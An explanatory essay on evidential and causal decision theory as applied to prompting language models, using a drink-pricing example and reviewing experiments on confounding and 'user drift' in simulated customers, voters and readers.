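An action A usually fails the test because it shares a common cause with the outcome Y, but it also fails if Y causes A. Visits to the doctor fail the test because illness leads people to make them. A similar pattern appears in a shop's records if the shop raises the price of whatever is selling fast.

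If the price is assigned at random, for example by a coin toss, it provides no evidence about the shop. As Hu and Li note, the ordinary conditional probability then equals the interventional probability.

An open path makes a gap between the two answers possible but not certain. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) states that when the condition fails, some set of probabilities compatible with the graph makes the answers differ. With other probabilities, the contributions of several backgrounds may cancel, or the gap may be too small to matter. If kiosks charged $8 on 55% of visits and supermarkets on 45%, conditioning would give 68% at $4 and 43% at $8, which is close enough to the true 70% and 40% for most sellers to use safely.

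Nobody can run the test on the numbers alone, however. The same table of purchases could describe customers with two impressions of the drink, that it is a luxury or that it is ordinary, instead of two kinds of shop. If a high price creates the impression of luxury, the share of customers with that impression still goes from 10% at $4 to 90% at $8, but this change is now an effect of the price and belongs in the answer. Raising the price would then increase purchases from 54% to 64%. Pearl makes the general point that data can neither support nor refute a graph in which a third variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. A user who has only the model's two percentages therefore can't tell whether the difference between them is the effect of the price or the effect of airports.

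### Did the model make a mistake?

An evidentialist can accept this arithmetic and reply that the user asked the wrong question. The user told the model that the drink cost $8, but not who had set the price or why. On that information, 64% is the right answer. Anyone betting on whether a customer bought the drink, knowing only that the price was $8, would do worse with 40%.

Even researchers who warn against these simulations accept much of this. Gui and Toubia call the associations a model makes between a product's price and its surroundings realistic, and useful for studying those correlations. They also caution that a poor result may reflect an ambiguous prompt rather than a limitation of the model. Lin and colleagues regard the shift in simulated people as a natural consequence of strong abductive reasoning, which is inference to the best explanation of the evidence. According to *From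 Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of the use of language models in psychology, models respond to an experimental prompt as if asked to describe a plausible scenario, when the researcher wanted to isolate one cause.

Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* gives the reply a firmer basis. Someone who learns that a thing has been made true learns more than someone who learns only that it is true. Carnap's principle of total evidence requires people to condition on everything they know, and a company that sets its own price knows that it did so. If it conditions only on the price being $8, it leaves out part of its evidence, which is a mistake by evidential standards too. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019) describes Glymour and Meek's account, on which people who maximize conditional expected utility will follow causal advice if they represent themselves as intervening and evidential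 advice if they don't. Glymour and Meek take no stand on which they should do.

The reply works well for a base model, which only continues documents. It is weaker for an assistant, which is supposed to work out what the user needs. If a client wondered about an $8 price, a human consultant would assume the client was thinking of charging it, and would either say what would happen if they did or ask what they meant. An assistant that answers 64% has misunderstood the request, even though the probability is correct.

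Anyone who gives this reply agrees with the causalist that P(Y | A) is the wrong basis for setting a price when A is described as briefly as it was in the prompt. The two sides still disagree about whether the seller needs a different kind of probability or only a better description of A.

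## The evidentialist reply: a fuller description removes the difference

Evidentialists answer that a fuller description removes the difference. The seller, like someone deciding whether to smoke in the lesion world, can state what makes the act and the outcome correlate, or how the act came about. In a prompt, either takes only a few extra words.

### The urge to smoke

The smoking lesion story leaves out how the lesion makes people smoke. The lesion probably gives them a craving, and people tend to notice their cravings.

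Suppose the lesion affects smoking only through a craving. Seven in eight people with the lesion have the craving, as do one in eight people without the lesion. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. These figures reproduce the smoking rates in the earlier table. In a population of a thousand, 275 people have the craving, and 175 of them have the lesion, so about 34% of people with the craving get cancer. The rate is the same whether or not they smoke, because the lesion is equally common among smokers and nonsmokers who have the craving. Among people without the craving, the rate is about 7%, whether or not they smoke.

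The craving is therefore evidence of a higher risk of cancer, and smoking adds no further evidence. A person who has noticed the craving and then applies EDT will assign the same risk to smoking and not smoking, and will choose the more pleasant of the two.

Philosophers call this the tickle defense. A tickle is any sign that the agent can notice and that screens off the act from the hidden state. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) gives the example of a person facing Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in the little finger whenever the million is in the box. Their choice then gives them no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

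Few decisions come with such a tickle. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells argued that rational people always have a "metatickle" that works just as well, which is knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If so, someone who knows those beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the cause that the act could provide. Richard Jeffrey made a similar argument, but used the beliefs and desires people have at the end of deliberation, because those are the ones they act on.

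Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), assumes that the unwelcome state influences the choice only through the agent's current beliefs and desires, and that the agent knows these well enough. If both assumptions hold, neither option is evidence about the state, and the two theories agree.

Caspar Oesterheld accepts this defense in the post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* and suspects that many causalists rely on something like it without realizing. He thinks that many of the patients whom EDT would supposedly keep away from the doctor would not bet on being ill at the odds the statistics suggest, even once they were sitting in the waiting room. His reason is that they don't believe sitting there makes them any likelier to be ill. If so, the statistic was never their own conditional probability, and it may describe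 other people who decided in a different way.

The same test works for the seller. If the company had just set the price at $8 everywhere and was waiting for the first sales figures, anyone there who knew how kiosks and supermarkets differ would bet on 40%, not 64%.

### Naming the shop

Stating the confounder in a prompt is the counterpart of noticing the craving. If the prompt includes "in a supermarket", an accurate predictor trained on accounts of the drink sales completes it with a purchase 50% of the time at $4 and 10% of the time at $8. This 40-point drop is the true effect of the price on supermarket customers.

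A company that sells in both kinds of shop can run the prompts for each and average the answers by its share of customers in each kind, which gives 70% at $4 and 40% at $8. It has to take those shares from its own records or from a prompt that doesn't mention the price. If it prompted the predictor for the location of a customer who sees an $8 price, the predictor would give a 90% probability of a kiosk, and the average at $8 would go back to 64%.

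The user can remove the bias without naming the confounder. As Vassend points out, the tickle lies on the path between the gene and smoking, so holding it fixed blocks the path as well as holding the gene fixed would. Suppose kiosks charge more only because most of their owners follow a policy of high prices, with occasional lapses. Stating the policy would also remove the bias. But most customers of shops with that policy are travelers, so the measured drop would be close to the 20 points found in kiosks, not the 30 points for customers in general. Similarly, the 34% risk of cancer applies to people with the craving, not to everybody.

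### Letting a coin set the price

The second reply requires no knowledge of the confounder. Glymour and Meek would condition on an action that makes the price $8, not on the price being $8. This action is a new variable on the causal graph, with an arrow into the price and no incoming arrows.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern reconstructs the argument from an axiom called the Causal Markov Condition. It implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they have a common effect that we have taken into account. The intervention and the kind of shop are not related in any of these ways, so the intervention is no evidence about the kind of shop.

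To see this in the drink example, suppose there are a thousand more visits, split equally between the two kinds of shop, and a coin toss sets the price for each visit. The purchases are again in brackets.

| | $4 | $8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk | 250 (225) | 250 (175) | 500 (400) |
| Supermarket | 250 (125) | 250 (25) | 500 (150) |
| All | 500 (350) | 500 (200) | 1,000 (550) |

P(buy | $4, set by coin) = 350/500 = 0.70

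P(buy | $8, set by coin) = 200/500 = 0.40

These are ordinary conditional probabilities, and they equal the interventional ones. If we pool these visits with the original thousand, customers buy the drink on 520 of the 1,000 visits at $8, or 52%. Adding the condition that a coin set the price removes the 500 ordinary visits and lowers the figure to 40%. Suppose a predictor is trained on accounts of all two thousand visits, and the writers always mention the coin if there was one. If the predictor is accurate, it will continue "A coin toss set the price of the drink at $8. The customer decides to..." with a purchase 40% of the time.

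The description has to say that the price came from something unconnected with the shop. It would not be enough to write that somebody set the price, because somebody sets every price, and the person who sets it in a kiosk knows that it is a kiosk.

The use of a coin must also be uninformative about the kind of shop. If nine in ten coin tosses took place in supermarkets, the two figures would be 54% and 16%. The 38-point drop would be the true effect on customers in that trial, but a company with equal sales in both kinds of shop would overestimate its losses if it relied on that figure.

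### Interventions as conditional probabilities

The machine-learning researchers Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) likewise argue, in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, that ordinary probability theory can answer causal questions if the model explicitly includes the situation in which somebody intervenes. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so larger doses can go with longer headaches even though aspirin shortens them.

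They model two settings together. In one, people choose their own dose, and in the other, somebody assigns it regardless of how bad the headache is. They assume that headaches start out equally severe in both settings and that bodies respond to aspirin in the same way. They then use survey data from the first setting to make predictions for the second, in which the expected length of a headache is proportional to t^(−c), where t is the dose and c is the strength of the drug's effect. They read P(Y | do(A)) as shorthand for the probability of Y given A in a randomized trial, and regard the "do" notation as useful but unnecessary. The assumptions that link the two settings are still causal, even though they are written as equations between probabilities.

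Huber proves a general result for causal models without loops. Such a model takes the values of some variables, called exogenous, as given and determines all the others by equations. A full set of exogenous values, u, is a context. Once we know the context and which variables somebody has set to what, we can work out the values of all the other variables.

Someone who learns only that the price is $8 changes their probabilities for the contexts, because some contexts lead to that price and others don't. Someone who learns that the price has been *made* $8 should assume that the context is still whatever it was. They should therefore condition on both the price and the context, then average over the contexts using their original probabilities:

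P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, u) × P(u)

This looks like the causalist's average over backgrounds, but u includes every exogenous variable, so the calculation requires only a list of which variables are exogenous, not a causal graph.

The right-hand side is an average of conditional probabilities. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows how to turn it into a single conditional probability. Suppose that in some context a supermarket would charge $4 today and the customer would buy the drink at $4 but not at $8. Without interference, the customer buys the drink at $4. If somebody sets the price at $8, the customer doesn't buy it. The original equations rule out this combination of context, price and outcome, but Huber includes such combinations among the possibilities. "The price has been made $8" is then a proposition like any other, true in exactly one possibility for each context,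 and conditioning on it gives the interventional probability. The result also covers interventions that only fix the odds of each price, as a coin toss does.

Huber calls the mathematics entirely trivial but thinks the conclusion is not, because it makes Glymour and Meek's version of CDT a kind of EDT. The conclusion depends on the contexts keeping their relative probabilities when we learn that somebody has intervened. This condition failed when most of the coin tosses took place in supermarkets.

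### People who don't know their own motives

Real agents often don't know why they want what they want, and a lesion might affect how a person decides without affecting their desires. The tickle defense fails in both cases. It can also fail for people who know their inclinations perfectly. In Stern's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor considers both what the person is inclined to do and whether they will follow through, so the act is still evidence about the prediction even when the person knows their inclination.

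Huttegger objects that Eells and Jeffrey say too little about deliberation. When a person in Newcomb's problem leans towards one box, this is evidence that the million is there. That evidence changes the expected value of each option, which may change how the person leans, and so on. Brian Skyrms showed that, even on Eells's and Jeffrey's own assumptions, this process doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. They agree more in Huttegger's alternative model, and conflict only when people expect not to be fully effective as agents. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's model to unstable decisions, where leaning towards an option makes it look worse, and finds that it gives no firm answer under one plausible account of the tickle.

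Ahmed doesn't need the defense to cover every case. If an act is still informative after the agent has considered everything they know, he thinks the agent should act on the evidence, and he argues that CDT gives bad advice in such cases. In one example, Alice believes that the past determines her choices, and she must choose between two bets on whether it has determined her to take Bet 2. If it has, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 wins $1. If it hasn't, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10. CDT recommends Bet 1 because Alice can't affect the past and Bet 1 is $9 better in either case. But she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2.

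Problems of self-knowledge mostly don't carry over to prompts, because the user can state what led the customer in the story to the shop even if the customer doesn't know. The user is also outside the story, and Oesterheld notes that the two theories agree about interventions on an isolated system from outside.

Schwarz has two further objections to Glymour and Meek that also concern agents. First, if earlier causes fully determine what a person does, that person cannot intervene in the technical sense but still has to choose, as a robot does. Second, if random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes made them take one box, these would count as interventions even though the person has no control over them. A user who writes a coin toss into a prompt can ignore both problems.

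However, users may not know what the confounder is. Suppose hot weather raises both the price and people's thirst. Naming the shop does not remove that bias, and users cannot detect it from the model's answers. A coin toss removes the influence of every confounder, including those nobody has thought of.

### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend presents a case in which conditioning on confounders doesn't help because there are none. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairs. You should leave it alone because that won't change how it behaves, whereas meddling will probably make it worse.

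Vassend shows that these two claims can't both be true of a single set of conditional probabilities. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of getting through a week without freezing if you leave it alone and a 50% chance if you meddle, and that you are equally likely to do either. The overall probability of a good week is then 70%. Meddling lowers it, but leaving the computer alone seems to raise it to 90%. The overall probability is an average over your possible acts, so if the probability given some acts is below it, the probability given others must be above it. CDT avoids this by treating non-interference as an act that leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

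The case is a weak objection to EDT's advice, which is still right here because 90% is better than 50%. Vassend accepts that EDT can give the right advice, but objects that it does so without capturing the natural reasoning behind it, and that you can no longer set your overall probability of a good week from the computer's past record. An evidentialist can answer the second point fairly easily. The past record is of a computer that nobody meddled with, so it should set the probability of a good week if you leave the computer alone.

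The arithmetic does apply to prompts, where it shows that the choice of baseline matters. A user might compare a prompt in which the owner tries to repair the computer with one that doesn't mention repairs. The second prompt covers both owners who tried a repair and owners who didn't, so if half of them tried, it gives 70%. The harm from trying a repair then looks like 20 points when it is really 40. To measure the full difference, the user has to state in the second prompt that the owner didn't try to repair the computer.

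Vassend also rejects Glymour and Meek's proposal, which requires one distribution for the undisturbed system and another for the system with the agent acting on it. The difference between the two is hard to explain without talking about causes. And if evidentialists may use whatever conditional probabilities they like, they can declare that the probability of cancer given smoking is the one CDT uses, which removes the disagreement between the two theories.

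This is a good objection to anyone who hoped to do without causal knowledge. It matters less to a seller, who needs the 40% figure whichever theory justifies it. But getting that figure still takes causal knowledge. The user supplies it by naming the shop in the prompt, which picks out the right confounder. If the prompt mentions a coin toss instead, the model's prediction has to reflect the fact that the toss is unrelated to the kind of shop.

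### When an intervention is itself a clue

Stern finds two gaps in Glymour and Meek's argument. One arises when people are unsure of the underlying probabilities. Suppose a pessimistic forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while an optimist gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent, and you think each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Only your uncertainty about the forecasters connects the two events, but if you then see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the pessimist more and raise your probability of bad air in Shanghai from 60% to about 67%.

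An intervention can be a clue in the same way. In Schwarz's example, the intervention doesn't affect the outcome. Under one hypothesis, each has a probability of 90%, and under the other, each has a probability of 10%. Someone who thinks the hypotheses equally likely and conditions on the intervention will raise their probability of the outcome from 50% to 82%.

Stern shows that the problem disappears if the intervention has the same probability under every hypothesis, because its occurrence then favors none of them. A fair coin meets this condition, but for human choices it would require something like the view that the chances never favor one option over another when a choice is genuine, which Stern concedes may be naive.

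This affects the wording of prompts. A predictor may be uncertain whether a story takes place in a rich area, where companies try high prices more often and customers are more willing to pay them. "The company decided to try a price of $8" would then be evidence that the area is rich. Saying that the company set the price at $8 because a fair coin landed heads would not be, since the coin is equally likely to land heads in a poor area.

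### Evidence from later events

The other gap concerns what happens after the intervention. Hitchcock (2016) extended Glymour and Meek's approach to cases with crystal balls and time travelers, and Stern shows in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that the approach gives the wrong causal answer in some of them.

One example, which Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, involves a burglar who will pick one of a thousand houses at random tonight and break down the door. Your infallible crystal ball shows your own front door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt a little. If you do, your probability of being burgled is only one in a thousand, because your kick explains the fallen door. If you don't, the burglar is the most likely explanation. But your kick doesn't affect which house the burglar picks, so a causal decision theorist should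 see no reason to kick.

Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't stop it from being evidence about the burglary. Either could bring the door down, and once we know that a common effect has occurred, each of its causes becomes evidence about the other. Stern's solution is to treat the later evidence as an intervention too, by conditioning on something having brought the door down independently of both you and the burglar. The kick is then no longer evidence about the burglary. Stern doesn't insist that the causal answer is correct here, and allows that perhaps you should kick the door.

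This objection applies to prompts more often than to people, because people rarely know the results of their choices in advance, whereas a user can easily write a later event into a prompt. Suppose travelers at kiosks buy a magazine on 60% of visits and supermarket customers on 20%, whatever the drink costs and whether or not they buy it. If a coin toss sets the price of the drink, a predictor should assign a 40% probability to a magazine purchase at either price. Now suppose the prompt also mentions that the customer bought the drink. At $8, 175 of the 200 buyers are at kiosks, so the probability rises to 55%. At $4, 225 of the 350 buyers are at kiosks, so it rises to about 46%. The higher price now seems to increase magazine purchases, even though it was set at random and has no effect on them.

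The user can fix this by leaving the purchase out of the prompt, but the owner of the crystal ball can't leave anything out, because EDT requires them to use everything they know. Stern's solution also works in a prompt. If the prompt says that a promoter hands the drink to every customer, having the drink is no evidence about the shop.

But the user can't leave out the fact that somebody wrote the account, and the writing also happens after the events described. If people wrote about the coin-toss visits only when the customer bought the drink, the predictor would give 55% and 46% for the magazine even if the prompt mentioned nothing that happened after the coin toss.

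## Experiments with simulated customers, voters and readers

The figures for the drink and the lesion describe an accurate predictor trained on accounts whose statistics we chose. Nobody knows the statistics behind a real model's training text, and a real model might not connect the price with the shop. Researchers have tested for such connections by changing the treatment (the factor whose effect they want to know) in a prompt and checking whether the model also changes facts that the treatment could not affect. They have also tried rewording the prompt in several ways to prevent these changes.

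### What a higher price implies

Gui and Toubia chose one popular product from each of 40 grocery categories, from ramen to batteries, and looked up its regular price at Walmart. They varied the stated price in steps of 20%, from zero to double the regular price, which gave 11 prices per product. For each product at each price, they drew 50 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024.

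The first tests looked at facts that an experimenter's choice of price could not affect. One prompt described a customer in a grocery store, gave a product's current price and left a blank for what the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price. In similar prompts, it also gave a higher price for a rival brand and more days until the product expired. In a longer prompt with many more blanks, the customer's purchase history also varied with the price. Some of the other associations in that prompt were realistic and harmless, such as larger grocery budgets for people with higher incomes.

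Gui and Toubia then asked whether the customer would buy the product, and asked the same question of 1,000 people recruited to represent the US population. Each person saw all 40 products at random prices. Fewer people said they would buy as the price rose, but GPT-4o-mini's purchase rate rose with the price at first and then fell. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which the model may rarely have seen in training.

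The inferred facts could explain the odd demand curve. A very cheap product might be close to its expiry date, and a high price seems more reasonable if the rival brand is expensive too. But the questions about expiry dates and rival prices came in separate prompts from the question about buying, so the experiment doesn't show that these inferences caused the curve's shape. A model that tends to write numbers close to those it has just read would also report higher past prices. And the human answers are statements of intention, so even a perfect match with them would not guarantee a good sales forecast.

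Simulated buyers don't always respond so strangely to price. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) reports a simulation of retail sellers and buyers in which the buyers were sensitive to price even when their prompts contained no persona definitions or price framing. Showing that the response is also the right size requires a comparison with people.

### Drawing the customer before the price

Gui and Toubia first tried to hold the customer's characteristics constant. For each product, they had the model invent 500 customers, including their ages, incomes and households, while the price was still blank, and then showed each customer every price. The customers' incomes could not depend on the price, because the model had written them first. The demand curve was closer to the human one but still wrong.

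*Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) describes a general procedure of this kind. The user draws a causal graph and lists possible sentences for each variable. The procedure then goes through the variables, taking causes before their effects. For each variable, the model computes the probability of each listed sentence, given only the sentences already chosen for that variable's direct causes. The procedure rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to draw one sentence at random.

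In a toy example with GPT-2, an early language model, the weather affects both where a runner trains and whether their marathon time improves. The model first completes "The weather outside is", perhaps with "cold". Given the runner's name and the weather, it then chooses between the gym and a run outside. The last prompt contains a friend's name and the weather, and the model chooses whether the marathon time will improve or worsen. This prompt leaves out the choice of training because the causal graph has no arrow from training to marathon time. Training and marathon time are therefore correlated only through the weather, much as smoking and cancer are correlated only through the lesion. As expected, the correlation weakened when Bynum and Cho took the weather into account.

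To simulate an intervention, the user first has the model generate the weather from a prompt that does not mention training, then writes in "to the gym" instead of letting the model choose. The weather therefore keeps its original probabilities. The user can also keep one runner's weather and names, change the training and regenerate only the text that follows. This gives both outcomes for the same simulated runner, which nobody can observe for a real person.

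For the drink, this means asking the predictor where the customer is and then mentioning the $8 price. This order gives 40%, the result that holds under an intervention. Mentioning the price first would give 64% with the same predictor and the same facts.

The procedure enforces any graph the user draws, even an absurd one. When Bynum and Cho tried a graph in which training and marathon time both affect the weather, the samples followed that too. The procedure does not control background details that the user leaves off the graph, such as the kind of shop. Such omissions may explain why Gui and Toubia's experiment with 500 simulated customers only partly succeeded, since their prompts fixed the customer's income but not the shop or the rival brand's price. Bynum and Cho add that the variables may also share a hidden common cause, because a single model, trained on one body of text, generates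 them all. They designed the procedure mainly to produce test data for statistical methods, so whether it helps predict real people is a separate question.

### Customers who notice too much

If unstated facts cause the problem, stating more of them might help. Gui and Toubia tried this for a 12-pack of Coca-Cola by adding that a similar product from another brand cost $8.26, which was also Coca-Cola's regular price. The 500 simulated customers then bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it if it cost more, so the demand curve became almost a step.

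Real shoppers are less attentive, and they care about more than price. Gui and Toubia attribute the step to focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a description mentions. In ordinary data analysis, an analyst adjusts for rival prices after the customers have decided, whereas a prompt shows the customer the rival price beforehand. The evidential view suggests that the model responds this way because people who mention a rival's price when writing about a shopper are usually describing someone who is comparing prices. The sentence fixes the rival's price, as intended, but it is also evidence about what the customer is thinking.

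Varying the rival brand's price across customers would smooth the curve. But a single shop charges one price for it on a given day, so the simulation would no longer describe that shop.

Gui and Toubia measured how much extra detail reduced the simulation's accuracy, using data from a panel of more than 2,000 people who had answered hundreds of questions about themselves and repeated the pricing survey. They gave the model 14 demographic traits for each person, then added psychological traits in 11 further stages. At each stage they compared the simulated and actual purchase rates for every product and price. The table gives the average difference, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

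| Traits in the prompt | Total | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 14 | 0.225 |
| Adding how easily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Adding two measures of impatience | 17 | 0.099 |
| Adding risk aversion | 18 | 0.141 |
| Adding loss aversion, financial literacy and numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| Adding four more attitudes, ending with environmentalism | 25 | 0.203 |
| Adding five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

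Adding one well-chosen trait to the demographics more than halved the error. Most of the traits added after it raised the error again, though even the longest description gave a smaller error than demographics alone. Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as a possible reason for the rise. But they added the traits in only one order, so the effect of the number of traits can't be separated from the effect of which traits were added. Risk aversion alone accounts for a large part of the rise, and the model may simply misuse that trait.

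### Telling the model about the experiment

Experimenters usually don't tell human participants what they are varying, because people who know may change their behavior. Most simulations copy this practice, called blinding. Gui and Toubia instead recommend telling the model about the experimental design. In their prompt, they explain that the customer is answering a survey, that the survey draws the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer doesn't know this. This disclosure serves the same purpose as the coin toss in the drink example.

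Disclosure reduced the average error in every OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, though the improvement ranged from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both figures are poor, given that a program that answered 50% for every product at every price could not have an average error above 0.5.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers. To test whether the training carried over to new kinds of products, they divided the products into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, rotating the groups. In a second version, they mixed in 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which contain no direct evidence about when people see a product and decline to buy it.

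| Training | Error with a blind test prompt | Error with a disclosed test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blind prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, disclosed prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blind prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, disclosed prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Human data helped far more than disclosure did. With the survey alone, disclosing the experiment in both training and testing lowered the error only from 0.134 to 0.113. In the fourth row, the Amazon records raised the error to 0.233 with a blind test prompt, but the same trained model had an error of only 0.126 when the test prompt disclosed the experiment. The model had evidently kept what it learned from the survey but did not use it when the prompt was blind.

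It is less clear which part of the disclosed prompt changes the model's answers. The blind prompt gives the model the role of a customer, while the disclosed one gives it the role of an expert in predicting customer behavior. The disclosed prompt also states the range of prices, which runs from zero to twice the regular price, so the model could infer the regular price from the midpoint. That alone could be enough for it to tell a bargain from a bad deal. To isolate the effect of disclosing randomization, researchers would have to use the same role and price range in both prompts and change only the description of how the price was set.

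Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, settle part of this. They repeated the pricing task on five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, adding an introduction that describes the experiment to the unchanged original prompt. All five failed to reproduce the human pattern with the blind prompt and succeeded with the introduction. With the introduction, GPT-4o's purchase rate fell steadily, from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. The change of role can't explain this result, and neither can a range in dollars, because the introduction gives the range only as a percentage of the regular price.

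The models' written reasoning also suggests a more specific explanation for part of the inverted U. Under the blind prompt, GPT-4o treated a price of zero as a possible mistake and declined to buy. With the introduction, it took the product to be free. Suspecting a mistake is still an inference about the reason for the price, but the reason is an error at the till rather than the kind of shop. This can't explain the whole shape, because Gui and Toubia still found an inverted U without the price of zero.

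Disclosure had less effect in a crowdfunding game that Kong and colleagues also simulated. Investors in this game don't know whether an invention is good. Inventors can promise them a bonus if the funding falls through, which costs more for a bad invention. An offer is therefore evidence of quality in the version where inventors choose whether to make it, but not in the version where chance decides. Among human players, good inventions got funding more often when inventors chose. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, even after the prompt explained how the bonus came about, because its investors favored bonuses even when chance had assigned them. It matched the human result only when the prompt also told it to use Bayes' rule. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the explanation.

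### Traits that a treatment cannot change

A researcher who simulates a new treatment has no human results to compare with. Lin and colleagues therefore propose checking the simulation by asking the simulated people about traits the treatment could not have changed, such as race. Epidemiologists call such measures negative control outcomes. If the simulated people's race varies with the treatment, the treatment has changed who is being simulated, which Lin and colleagues call user drift.

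The measure of drift is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. Suppose one treatment yields 30% Republicans, 40% Democrats and 30% independents, and the other yields 45%, 30% and 25%. The differences are 15, 10 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.15, meaning that 15% of one group would have to change party to match the other.

Lin and colleagues note that chance also produces some distance. If a trait splits evenly between two answers and the treatment has no effect on it, the average distance is still about 0.10 with 30 answers per treatment and about 0.25 with 5.

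The experiments covered three situations, and the prompt for each simulated person gave only an age and a sex from a real dataset. In the first, simulated voters read a statement saying either that border security should be a top concern or that reform matters more than enforcement, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, simulated readers and film viewers discussed a book or film with an AI recommender instructed to be positive or negative about it, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls included race, citizenship, party and ideology. Voters also answered five other policy questions, and readers and viewers said whether they had already heard of the book or film.

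Lin and colleagues ran 100 simulated people through each situation 30 times with each treatment. They used five open models with 4 to 31 billion parameters. They also used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but could afford only 10 people and 5 runs with it. They asked each follow-up question in a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another.

Before any correction, they found substantial drift across models and situations, but its size varied widely. Since they attribute drift to strong inference, they suspect that better models drift more. The film results fit this idea, since the two models they expected to be weakest at such inference, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, hardly drifted. The voter results fit it less well, since Gemma 3 4B drifted most in that experiment.

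To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people further questions after the treatment, pooled the answers from both treatments, and picked one answer at random for each person. They added that answer to the person's description, restarted the experiment with the longer description for both treatments, and repeated the process in small batches. They added region, income, education, marital status and religion first, then answers to 20 questions written for the situation, such as how voters think immigration affects their local economy.

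In the voter experiment, adding the first few demographic traits increased the drift in several models. Lin and colleagues compare this to a known statistical problem in which adjusting for some background variables but not others can make a bias worse. This could happen if a statement led the model to infer two traits that shift a voter's politics in opposite directions. Fixing one trait would then stop it from offsetting the other. Adding religion generally reduced the drift, and the targeted questions reduced it further until it leveled off. In the conversations about books and films, the procedure worked well for some models and hardly at all for others, notably GPT-OSS-20B.

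The measured effect of the treatments also changed during the early rounds and then settled. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, but the settled value isn't necessarily right. One targeted question is whether the voter believes US borders are currently secure. A real voter who reads about threats to national security might change this belief and therefore want the government to do more. Fixing the belief in the description removes this part of the true effect along with the bias. Fixing the impression of luxury in the drink example would be the same mistake.

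Some of the negative controls raise a similar difficulty. A statement citing national security could really change how much priority people give to terrorism, one of the five policy questions. For the books, some models showed little change in demographic traits while the measured effect kept changing, so those traits did not reflect whatever was changing. A useful control has to respond to the inferred person but not to the treatment, and it is hard to be sure of both.

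Pooling the answers from the two treatments can also give the wrong population. Suppose that only 20% of drink customers are in kiosks, and the shops charge $8 as often as before. Kiosks then account for 69% of visits at $8 and 3% of visits at $4. An equal mixture of the two contains 36% kiosks instead of 20%, so the estimated drop in purchases would be 33 points when the true drop is 36. Drawing the shop before mentioning a price, as Bynum and Cho do, avoids this error.

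These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Gui and Toubia, whose simulation got worse after the first few traits. Lin and colleagues compared one simulated group with another, whereas Gui and Toubia compared simulated people with real ones. Extra detail could make both simulated groups consist of the same people while making those people less realistic, and comparing the groups only with each other would not reveal the loss of realism.

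### The wording is part of the treatment

All of these experiments change a prompt and attribute the change in the answers to one factor. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can change one factor of a prompt alone. Replacing "male" with "female" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and models often respond to changes in wording that leave the meaning intact. Every edit is therefore what epidemiologists call a compound treatment.

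Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance, so the changed answers in the first test may not be evidence of gender bias.

They recommend comparing every edit with a baseline. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens as the edit. The match matters because paraphrases that change more tokens have larger effects. For one question about medical care, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. A simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a family member came to the appointment.

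Yang and colleagues used these baselines to revisit a study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests against the matched paraphrase were statistically significant, all of them for the smaller model's response to colorful language. Asking the same question repeatedly, which measures only the model's ordinary randomness, was too lenient a baseline. The edit had more effect than that randomness in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not clearly greater than that of a paraphrase.

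The method can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller Llama model's answer changed in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%. In another test, Qwen models classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Making the subject female shifted the models slightly but consistently towards "nurse", although for the larger model it changed only 0.7% more answers than a paraphrase did.

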